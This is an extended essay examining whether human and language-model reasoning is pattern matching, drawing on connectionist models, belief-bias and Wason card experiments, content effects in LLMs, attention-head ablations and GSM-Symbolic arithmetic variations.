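Few people, if any, can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. But someone who has learned long multiplication can write one number under the other and see that the first step is to put a 6 below the 3 and the 2. Once the 6 is there, they can see what to write next. With practice, people can imagine the page and do simple sums in their heads. Syllogisms work the same way. Given that all A are B and no C are B, a person can draw a circle for A inside a circle for B, draw a circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C.

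To show how settling can produce a sequence of thoughts, Rumelhart and colleagues built a network of 67 units that plays noughts and crosses. Eighteen units represent the pieces on the board and nine represent the possible moves. The other 40 detect patterns along the eight lines, such as two of the opponent's pieces in a row, which strongly excites the unit for the blocking move. The network settles on a move, the board changes, and the network settles again. The researchers then connected it to a near copy that played the opponent, and the two networks played out an imagined game. They designed the detectors themselves, so the demonstration shows that a settling network can carry out a sequence of steps, but not that it could learn to.

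Rumelhart and colleagues admit that inventing a new notation is harder to explain. It seems to require insight into the problem, and they allow that it may involve abstract thinking outside their account. They add that people seldom have to invent one, because their culture supplies notations developed from older ones. This is a fair description of a child learning multiplication, but it leaves open how people developed the method in the first place.

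Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also hold that people do mathematics by extending a pattern-matching mind with "cognitive prostheses". These include numerals, mathematical notation, maps, diagrams, clocks and language itself, and they let people handle larger and more abstract patterns. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas find it ironic that George Boole developed his algebra to describe the laws of human thought, since it proved so useful in computers because they can work out logical relations regardless of content, which people find difficult.

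Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects, and that they do so because language compresses information. It is easier to predict what comes next from a description that leaves out irrelevant detail. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. If Rothschild is right, the general reasoning of networks that match patterns comes from a system of symbols. However, text also contains conclusions that people have already reached by reasoning, so we can't tell from the success of language models how much of it is due to compression.

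A reasoning model uses its chain of thought much as Rumelhart's calculator uses paper.

### Making sense of nonsense

The nonsense-word tests by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas are striking recent evidence of how much pattern matching can do. In these tests, nonsense words replace the content words of a passage, while the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed" stay the same. Each replacement is arbitrary, but a repeated word gets the same one each time.

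One passage explained that federal law in the United States overrides state law. It began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle almost exactly, but it turned the example, a Massachusetts law on hearing-aid labels, into one about cigarette labels in an unnamed state. The passage came from a published paper, so the model may have seen it in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply that no model recovered the reference to hearing aids, which suggests that the models were reconstructing the text rather than retrieving it.

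They then replaced every content word in the passage with "BLANK", so repeated words could no longer be identified. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the principle, again with cigarettes in the example, and this time it named Massachusetts. Nothing in the blanks identifies that state. The model may have memorized the passage or drawn on information about a real dispute over the state's tobacco rules.

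Other tests used text too new to be in the training data. In one, Gemini translated a nonsense version of a report about an American football player on the day the sports network ESPN published the original. The numbers were unchanged, and the model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards". It also recovered the offer of a one-year deal for $12 million. But it named the wrong teams and turned "seven years of relative mediocrity" into "earlier seasons of steady growth".

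The third example was a recent Reddit post. The writer had bought *ontbijtspek*, a kind of Dutch bacon, and wanted to know whether people in the Netherlands eat it raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version into a question about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored one word, "Netherlands", the model wrote about someone who had bought smoked meat from the sandwich section of a Dutch supermarket and had searched in English and Dutch without finding a clear answer. The main remaining error was that the meat was beef instead of pork.

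To go beyond single examples, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested 150 passages of 250 words each, from fiction, podcasts, and film and television scripts. They computed an embedding for each original and each translation and measured how similar the two were, with 1 meaning identical. The scores varied widely. They call this a rough measure. A translation that gets the topic right but the facts wrong can still score well, and they give no baseline for unrelated texts of the same kind.

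They explain the results with *construction grammar*, the linguist Adele Goldberg's theory that a language is a large stock of learned patterns. Some are fixed phrases, such as "kick the bucket". Others have gaps, such as "jog ___ memory", and the most general are templates, such as the one behind both "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". On this theory, these patterns together narrow down what a nonsense passage means. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare the process with reading a blurred word, which is illegible alone but clear in a sentence.

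Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that the process is very human, but people seem to be worse than the models at reading these passages. They suggest that the models may have learned more complex patterns from far more text, or may use much the same patterns more effectively. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, the claim that people and models use the same process rests largely on the analogy with blurred words.

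The results are better evidence of comprehension than of reasoning. The models had to find the text that best fitted the clues, and never had to draw a conclusion that the original writer hadn't drawn. The Dutch post involves something like inference to the best explanation, since the model had to combine a place, a shop and a worry about safety to work out what the food might be. The football report counts against the models. Its author warned that one fine season shouldn't make us forget seven mediocre years. The translation kept the form of this argument but replaced the mediocre years with years of steady growth, so it no longer worked as a warning.

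A better test of reasoning would ask about something the passage doesn't state. Rothschild does this in ordinary English by asking a model what will happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, which the model couldn't answer by restoring missing words.

### Could the thesis be false?

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People reach most everyday and expert conclusions by recognising a situation as similar to earlier ones.
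2. To recognise something is to find the interpretation that best fits many learned patterns at once.
3. A train of thought is a series of recognitions, each of which supplies cues for the next.
4. Logic and mathematics are trains of thought about symbols, either on paper or in the imagination.
5. Therefore reasoning, including logic and mathematics, is pattern matching.

If the argument succeeds, we can't conclude that a language model doesn't reason just because it matches patterns. But the argument doesn't show that any model does reason, because some pattern matching, such as seeing a face in a cloud, isn't reasoning.

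Hume and Simon support the claim about everyday and expert conclusions. The claim about logic and mathematics is more ambitious, and the evidence for it is weaker. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe one encouraging result. Smolensky encoded the laws of electrical circuits in the connections of a network. Given part of a situation, such as a rise in one resistance at constant voltage, the network filled in the rest. It was right 93% of the time, though only on problems about circuits.

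A more basic worry is that "pattern" covers so much that no evidence could count against the thesis. Massaro complains that Margolis's hypothesis has "no predictive power". Margolis explains mistakes on a well-known logic puzzle by saying that people answer a different question, one that makes sense in everyday life. But he can find an everyday situation to justify any answer to the puzzle, so his explanation doesn't predict which answer people will give.

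The problem extends beyond Margolis, because any two things are alike in some way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that they are alike in infinitely many ways. For instance, you and a pine tree are both less than 2,000 feet tall and about 93 million miles from the Sun. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos but continues past 1,000 with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that this follows the same pattern. We can't predict anything from the claim that people extend the patterns they have learned until we specify which similarities matter.

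A particular network's weights determine which inputs it treats alike, so researchers can test claims about that network. The general thesis that reasoning is pattern matching needs a comparable restriction on what counts as a pattern. If a pattern can have gaps that anything may fill, then "if p then q; p; therefore q" is a pattern, and people who believe the mind follows rules of logic already accept the thesis.

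Construction grammar suggests a suitable restriction. The gap in "jog ___ memory" accepts "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". If all the patterns that people reason with have selective gaps like this one, the thesis predicts that people's reasoning will vary with the subject matter, as in Studdiford and Lupyan's example of Ali and the painting. Someone whose reasoning never varied in this way would be a counterexample, so experiments on human errors can test this version of the thesis.

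### Does following a proof take more than patterns?

The forum post *Rationality is about pattern recognition, not reasoning* extends its argument to written proofs, which seem a clear case of reasoning by rules. It says that good mathematicians see the result first and write the proof last, to check that they were right. This may be true of how they discover results, but it doesn't explain how they check them.

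Bechtel and Abrahamsen draw on Bechtel's experience of teaching logic. Students learned the valid argument forms and saw demonstrations of why they were valid, yet error rates of 25% on fairly simple tests were not unusual. They often confused "if p then q; p; therefore q" with the invalid "if p then q; q; therefore p". Many of those who struggled copied out a template of each form and compared the templates with the problem. With practice they improved and relied less on the templates.

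Bechtel and Abrahamsen then trained a network to identify the form of an argument and judge whether it was valid. After training on a third of their 576 arguments, the network was right on about three quarters of the next third. After training on both thirds, it was right on 84% of the rest. Guessing would have been right one time in eight. The network did about as well as an average student, so pattern recognition can account for that level of skill.

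A proof demands much more. If a reasoner has an independent 84% chance of judging each step correctly, the chance of judging ten steps correctly is

0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

A proof with 100 steps requires about 99.9% accuracy per step for a 90% chance of getting them all right. Writing the proof down helps because a reader can recheck each line. Rechecking catches slips, but it doesn't help someone who has learned the wrong template.

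It is also unclear what makes one template right and another wrong. Bechtel and Abrahamsen read Wittgenstein as saying that a group's practice is the only standard. A critic can reply that the valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever anyone's practice is, and that a table of every combination of true and false shows this. Recognition may explain how someone reads the table, but a person can match an argument to a template without knowing why the template is valid.

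On the other hand, rules can't fully replace recognition. To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that the case falls under it, and a further rule for doing this would start Carroll's regress again. So following a proof takes some recognition. It may also take a grasp of rules, depending partly on whether someone who can check every line but can't say why the steps are valid has followed the proof.

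### Marcus and the algebra of thought

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that pattern matching leaves out something essential. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, repeats an argument from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that intelligence needs variables and operations on them. In y = x + 2, for example, x can be any number, including one the reasoner has never seen. Marcus holds that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, that symbolic systems generalise well but learn poorly, and that AI should combine them.

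Bechtel and Abrahamsen's network deals only with arguments about four sentences, A, B, C and D, which use up all the codes that its input allows. It cannot even be given an argument about a fifth sentence, E, whereas a student who understands the argument's form can apply it to E at once.

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues looked for such rules in seven-month-old infants. They played the infants syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then played new syllables. The infants paid more attention when the new syllables broke the pattern, so they had learned more than particular sounds. Indiana University's *What is involved in solving the Marcus et al. task?* describes two possible explanations. The infants may have extracted a rule with variables, A B A. Or they may have stored relations of similarity, such as that the third sound is like the first and unlike the second. Near misses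 such as "ga ti ka" could help decide between these, because similarity comes in degrees, while a sequence either fits the rule or doesn't. Even the rule-based explanation includes a pattern matcher, which checks new sequences against the rule.

Defenders of pattern matching have two main answers to Marcus. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposes that even when a network satisfies many soft constraints at once, we can describe its behavior at a higher level as applying rules in sequence. On this view, the algebra describes the network's behavior rather than the mechanism that produces it.

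Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas answer instead that people do algebra with the help of notation. This makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. Recent models do better when they can write and run computer code, which Marcus counts in his favour because code is a symbolic system. But Rumelhart and colleagues would expect a pattern matcher to do better with code, just as a person does better with pencil and paper. Both sides agree that symbols help, but they disagree about whether the mind itself needs to contain them.

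How to build AI is a separate dispute. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". Sutton could be right about this even if Marcus is right about the mind, because a network might develop operations on variables without anyone building them in, much as the transformer trained by Wu and colleagues did.

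## Do people reason by the form of a problem or by its content?

If people reason with patterns that fit some subjects better than others, the subject of a problem should affect how well they solve it, even when the logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect. They have looked for it since at least the 1920s and have found it in many kinds of reasoning, but they disagree about its cause.

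### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is D and 7. A D with some other number behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. Turning over the 3 is useless, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3. Fewer than one in ten of Wason's participants chose the right pair. Most participants chose D, but far more of them chose 3 than 7.

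Many more people solve the puzzle when it has a familiar setting. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each card stands for a person in a bar. The rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The right choice is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Mathematical training helps with the abstract version, but mathematics students and academic mathematicians still got it right less than half the time in a study by Inglis and Simpson.

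The two versions differ in more than their subject matter. With the letters, people must find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that humans evolved a special ability to catch people who break social rules. If that is why the bar version is easy, the puzzle is weak evidence about reasoning in general. A content effect in a task without social rules would be better evidence.

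### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested students at Plymouth Polytechnic on arguments like this one, given here in slightly simpler words:

- No cigarettes are cheap.
- Some addictive things are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps it valid but changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which most people don't believe. Evans and colleagues made invalid arguments by keeping the premises and reversing the conclusion. This gave them every combination of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions.

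In the first experiment, students read each argument inside a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. They had to assume that everything in it was true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. In the second, one group saw only the premises. The groups also differed in whether and when they explained their thinking aloud, but neither change made a significant difference. The third experiment's instructions were stricter and told students twice to accept a conclusion only if it followed logically. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

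| Conclusion | First experiment (24 people) | Second (64 people) | Third (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Logic and belief both affected the answers. In the first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when the two agreed and 27% when they conflicted.

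The figures also rule out the simple explanation that people follow logic on some problems and belief on the rest. If they did, the acceptance rates in the two middle rows would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 138%, 128% and 120%. A general tendency to say yes can't explain the excess, because the top and bottom rows do add up to about 100%. Evans and colleagues consider the possibility that people accept a conclusion they agree with and only check the logic of one they don't. Another is that people don't realise that a conclusion can be compatible with the premises without following from them. The materials may also have contributed, since a separate group rated the unbelievable conclusions as only mildly unbelievable.

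Students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion tended to mention the premises when they explained their answers, and those who rejected it tended to mention irrelevant facts. In the third experiment, each student judged two arguments of this kind, and 15 of the 32 accepted one and rejected the other. Many students apparently reasoned from the premises in one case and from their beliefs in the other.

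Psychologists have replicated belief bias many times, as Evans notes in *Psychology of Human Thought*. Robison and Unsworth found it among 157 participants in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (2016), and the participants were also slower when validity and believability conflicted. Someone who judged only whether the conclusion was believable would have no reason to slow down. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* explains such delays by proposing that people process logic and belief in parallel, notice any conflict between the two, and need time to resolve it.

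### Is 798 an even number?

Most people have little practice with syllogisms, which may be why they do them badly. But people also make mistakes with rules that every educated adult knows, as *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013) shows. A whole number is even if its last digit is even, yet some people who could state the definition in full classified 798 as odd, even without time pressure. People also often refused to call a triangle with three unequal sides a triangle.

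A sizeable minority also said that 400 is more even than 798. This is weaker evidence, because someone can think 400 a better example of an even number and still classify both correctly. *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013) describes a result that is harder to explain this way. Participants imagined a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every entrant had the same chance of winning. They tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

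Lupyan concludes that people only approximate rules and never fully set aside the details of the particular case. For example, 798 looks like an odd number because two of its three digits are odd. Checking the last digit takes one step and almost no memory, so the difficulty of the calculation is unlikely to explain why people make mistakes like calling 798 odd. However, most people know that 798 is even, and as Lupyan told Barncard, people can build computers that follow such rules perfectly.

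### Language models show similar effects

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether language models have content effects too. They wrote new problems, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, and gave them to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They also tested 625 people in the UK on all three tasks, and another 360 on the card puzzle alone.

In the easiest task, participants compared sizes. For example, they had to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, then choose whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models were usually right, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, the people and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed. As in Plymouth, they erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions too readily.

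People did no better overall on the card puzzle than they would have by picking two cards at random, which gives the right answer one time in six. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary. The models were more accurate than the people and also did better with realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

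When people made mistakes, they tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less often, and more often chose a card like the F, which has no bearing on the rule. However, the models' mistakes depended partly on how the researchers scored the models.

These models have no built-in mechanism for catching cheats, so Lampinen and colleagues suggest that general learning can produce a content effect on the card puzzle. They propose that models may copy the mistakes people make in the training text, or that people and models may both have learned to rely on what is believable because most of what they encounter is believable. If models are copying, their resemblance to people doesn't help explain why people make these mistakes.

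Later work found the same effects more widely. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites an experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues in which models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. It also cites a 2025 study by Balappanawar and colleagues that found content effects across several rules of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

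By 2026 researchers were holding a competition to reduce the problem, SemEval-2026 Task 11, in which systems judge whether syllogisms are valid. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula, in which CE is the size of the content effect:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A system's score equals its accuracy if it shows no content effect, and is lower if it shows any. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that translates each syllogism into formal logic and passes it to a theorem prover, a program that checks validity from the symbols alone. A person does something similar when they draw circles for a syllogism instead of solving it in their head.

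### Stoves, paintings and people who turn around

In syllogisms the right answer depends only on the form, so the subject matter can only distract. But most everyday reasoning depends on knowing about the things involved. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore wrote 433 short problems about ordinary causes and effects, in 11 categories. Each problem had two possible answers, and some were about the outcome of an event while others were about its likely cause. In January 2025 they tested 142 people on 55 problems each, so about 18 people answered each problem. They later gave the same problems to 46 language models.

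People averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. They did better when an action changed something than when it didn't. For changes in an object's state, such as a glass breaking, they scored 92% when the change happened and 79% when it didn't. The direction of the question could matter even more. In one problem, Ali turns on the stove and the soup gets colder, and 95% of people correctly said the soup was on the table, not the stove. But when people were told the soup was on the table and asked what happened to it, only 31% said it got colder.

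People also scored higher on compass directions when the problem was about a distant place such as a city (64%) than when it was about something nearby such as a painting (58%). Studdiford and Lupyan had predicted this gap because a painting brings to mind a room. If that explanation were right, questions about left, right, front and behind should be easier for nearby things, but in the category averages they were harder, at 67% against 75% for distant places. The categories also contain somewhat different questions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of distance.

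The model that matched people best was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged the results for each of the 11 categories, separately for questions about causes and about outcomes, and compared the model's 22 averages with people's. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match on individual problems was only moderate, and averaging removes much of the variation between them.

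To find out whether people were just being careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people. Later in the session, they repeated questions that each person had got wrong, then asked for a written justification. People who had got a question wrong the first time were more likely to get it wrong the second time, by an estimated factor of 3.84, and they defended their wrong answers. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors.

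Studdiford and Lupyan wrote six scenarios, each in 16 versions that differed only in one object. In the stove scenario, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. When the object on the table was stew, fewer than 1% correctly said it would get colder. Across all 96 problems, the Gemma model's answers correlated with people's at 0.40.

The people who chose "warmer" for the stew may not have made a mistake. Readers of a story usually assume that its details matter, and a person who turns on a stove near a pot of stew is probably about to heat it. A cup of coffee on a table doesn't suggest heating as strongly, so someone with an excellent model of how kitchens work could give different answers about stew and coffee. "Colder" also assumes that the stew started hot. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous,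 and ask only which answer is more likely. Still, some of the answers they count as correct are hard to defend. When Ali throws a bowling ball that was close by, the "correct" answer is that it is still close by, and fewer than 10% of people agreed.

The compass problems are better evidence of error, since turning around can't move a painting from east to west. Only 31% of people got this right for a painting to the east of Ali, and only 33% got it right for Milwaukee. Here people seem to have mistakenly assumed, regardless of content, that turning around reverses every direction. Other pairs do show a difference by content. For example, 64% were right about Milwaukee to the south and 38% about a box to the south. Each of these figures is rough because so few people answered each problem.

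### Sorting and removing attention heads

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models, using activation patching and ablation, to find out what produced the humanlike answers. They sorted the attention heads as follows:

1. They took a problem, such as the one in which a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around.
2. They wrote three variants that changed the right answer, by replacing "North" with "South", "East" or "West". They wrote three more that left it unchanged, by replacing "painting" with "vase", "plant" or "statue".
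3. They swapped one head's output on the original problem for its output on a variant.
4. They measured how far this changed the model's preference for the right answer.
5. They repeated this for every head and every problem, and averaged the results.

The model's preference is the gap between the scores that it gives to the two answers before it turns them into probabilities. The effect of a swap is the change in that gap:

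preference = score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)

effect of a head = preference before the swap − preference after the swap

Studdiford and Lupyan called a head *content-sensitive* if swaps from the painting-to-vase kind of variant had more effect than swaps from the north-to-south kind, and *abstraction-sensitive* if they had less. For the larger set of models, they estimated these effects with a shortcut that counts only a head's direct influence on the output. They report that these estimates agree well with the results of removing heads.

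Activity in the content-sensitive heads was a better predictor of how many people would get a problem right than activity in the abstraction-sensitive heads. After controlling for the type of problem and simple statistics about its wording, the advantage was small, at most about five percentage points of the variation.

They then removed increasing numbers of heads, up to half of those in the model. In the Gemma model, the correlation with people's answers was on average about 0.20 lower after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads lowered the correlation no more than removing heads at random. Across 15 models, the difference between the two kinds was about 0.14. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models respond in humanlike ways because they match patterns, even though they also contain abstract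 representations.

The ablations show that the models' match with people depends on heads that carry information about content, but they are weaker evidence that the models reason by matching patterns. A head that only passes the word "painting" to a general procedure would count as content-sensitive, although the procedure would be non-content-specific in Shea's sense. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may deprive later, more abstract steps of their input. A fairer comparison would remove random heads from the same layers. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than removing the others did, so part of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage to the models.

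The result is almost inevitable for the 96 problems that differ in a single object, because if two problems differ only in the words "coffee" and "stew", only components that respond to those words can make a model answer them differently. The fact that these differences resemble those in people's answers is more informative.

### Does the match with models tell us how people reason?

Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. If one pupil misunderstands long division and another copies the first pupil's work, both will hand in the same errors. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may likewise be copying people's mistakes.

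The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that rarely makes mistakes can't share people's mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models still match patterns but have learned abstractions better suited to the task, though they acknowledge that they couldn't examine the models' internals. If pattern matching can produce either these mistakes or almost none, then making them isn't evidence of pattern matching.

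DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people more often got wrong, even when Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the type of problem. This shows that the same problems are hard for both, but they may still solve them in different ways, since a sum with more digits takes longer by almost any method.

People can also notice and correct these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that someone who says the painting has moved to the south can reconsider and see the mistake. They conclude only that everyday causal reasoning makes heavy use of pattern matching, and allow that people may also have abstract models of the world.

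### Competence limited by time and memory

The main rival explanation is that people can reason abstractly but lack the time, memory or attention to do it fully. Checking whether a conclusion follows takes effort, and believable conclusions are usually true, so it can be sensible to stop checking early and trust one's beliefs.

A simple version of this idea supposes that people check the logic with probability *c* and otherwise go by belief. When logic and belief agree, they are always right. When the two conflict, they are right with probability *c*, so

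content effect = 1 − c

This predicts a content effect in anyone who doesn't always check. To fit Evans and colleagues' third experiment, *c* has to be about 0.53 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.33 for believable ones, which would mean people check more often when they don't believe the conclusion. Finding more content effects won't decide between the two explanations, since both predict them.

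Extra time is a better test. If people have the competence, the content effect should shrink towards zero as they get more time and a stronger reason to use that competence. If they rely on patterns throughout, extra time should help only when it brings better cues to mind. The evidence so far is mixed. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, slower participants did better on the card puzzle, but the improvement was clear only with realistic rules, which is the opposite of a shrinking content effect. Participants also chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people. Offering a 50p bonus for a correct answer made no significant difference. People still made the mistakes about 798 without time pressure. But the delays that Robison and Unsworth found suggest that people process the logic of a problem even when it conflicts with their beliefs.

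Studdiford and Lupyan treat the consistency of errors on the retest as evidence against the idea that people apply a competence imperfectly. But it is evidence only against random lapses, because someone who always stops checking at the same point to save effort will make the same mistake each time.

A more decisive experiment would randomly assign people to short or unlimited time, with or without paper for notes, on problems that have clear answers and are identical except for one object. Another would correct a person once and test how far the correction spreads. Suppose someone learns that a painting to their north is still to their north after they turn around. If the mistake came from failing to apply an abstract model of directions, the correction should carry over at once to boxes, dogs and cities. If it came from separate learned patterns, the person should improve first on similar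 objects, such as vases and statues, and may still make the mistake with cities such as Milwaukee.

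## What do the failures of language models show about reasoning?

Someone who learns that turning around doesn't move a painting should be able to infer that it doesn't move a city either. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such connections are found throughout human thought and that neural networks can't explain them. Researchers have since tested networks by looking for cases where these connections fail.

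### Jerry loves Paul

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity*. With an example from Millière and Buckner, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. In general, the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others that have the same parts.
2. This is too regular to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
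3. If thoughts consist of symbols that rules combine, the explanation is easy. Anyone who has the symbols for Jerry, Paul and loving, and a rule for combining them, can form both thoughts.
4. Associations don't explain it. A network could learn to respond correctly to "Jerry loves Paul" and still have no idea what to do with "Paul loves Jerry".
5. So a network either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by containing symbols and rules. In the second case it is just one way of building a symbolic system.

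The argument allows that some network might turn out to be systematic. Its point is that nothing about associations guarantees this.

Smolensky replied that thoughts need parts, but the parts don't have to be symbols. A network can have one pattern of activity for Jerry as the lover and another for Paul as the one loved, and represent the whole thought by adding the two patterns. If Jerry and Paul switch roles, the sum is different. Critics can answer that such a network is still a symbolic system, and it isn't obvious what would settle the dispute.

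Another reply is that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a rule that accepts "Jerry" only as the first word of a sentence. Defenders of symbols therefore have to add that the mind's rules are general. Defenders of networks can similarly add that training produces general procedures, though experiments would have to test whether it does.

Researchers usually control what a network sees in training and then test it on new combinations. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect at using a familiar word in a new position in a familiar kind of sentence. But Yao and Koller found that transformers fail almost completely at building a new kind of structure, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Researchers later traced some of these failures to accidental features of the test, such as a link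 between a structure and its place in the sentence. Transformers did much better once researchers removed these features.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented tasks, each with its own rules, so that it learned to work out new rules from a few examples. It became as accurate as people at following new instructions, and it made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations, and on instructions with more repetitions than its training examples had. An ideal symbolic system would not fail in these ways, but people aren't perfectly systematic either. So how much these failures matter depends on whether the network is meant to model people or an ideal symbolic system.

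### Interpolation and extrapolation

Systematicity matters most when a problem takes a learner beyond the range of its examples. Suppose a learner knows the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and estimates other squares by drawing straight lines between them. For 5.5 it takes the midpoint of 25 and 36, which is 30.5, close to the right answer of 30.25. For 20 it has to extend the last line, from 81 to 100, and gets 290 instead of 400. Someone who knows the rule gets both right, so success at 20 is much better evidence of a rule than success at 5.5.

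It is hard to tell which problems lie outside a language model's training examples. A problem can be familiar in its wording and new in its length, or the reverse, and outsiders seldom know exactly what was in the training text. Researchers have therefore mostly taken problems that models solve and changed them slightly. Millière and Buckner mention models that could solve advanced mathematics problems but failed on variations of the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If a model keeps giving the well-known answer when the question has changed, it is probably responding to the new question's resemblance to the original.

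### Telephone calls and small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on systematic variations of problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers, which produced 50 sets of 100 problems. The new numbers stayed close to the original range, so the arithmetic was no harder.

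The scores varied from set to set. For one model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect this from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But consider a solver that has an 80% chance of getting any problem right, whatever its names and numbers. Its score on a set of 100 problems has a standard deviation of

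√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or four points. The best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart. So gaps of 12 or 15 points show that the models make occasional mistakes, but not that particular names or numbers cause them.

The comparison with the original problems is more informative. On the originals, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the top of their range on the altered versions, or above it. One explanation is that the originals had leaked into the training text. GPT-4o showed a negligible difference between the original and altered versions. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

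Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding clauses. For example, a 60-minute telephone call at 60 cents a minute costs $36. If the price drops to 50 cents after ten minutes, the call costs $31. A further drop to 30 cents after 25 minutes makes it $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 makes it $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and it fell faster as the clauses accumulated. They take this as a sign that the models weren't reasoning formally. But any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer problems, and they acknowledge that one clause can add more than one step.

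The best-known test in "GSM-Symbolic" added an irrelevant detail to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy dropped in every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. Several models did no better after being shown eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant detail.

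This is better evidence of pattern matching than a lower score on longer problems, because the mistake has a recognisable source. In school arithmetic, "but five of them" usually introduces a subtraction. A reader might also assume, as with the stew on the table, that the detail is there for a reason. That would explain why a solver looks for a use for the five kiwis, but it doesn't justify subtracting them, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

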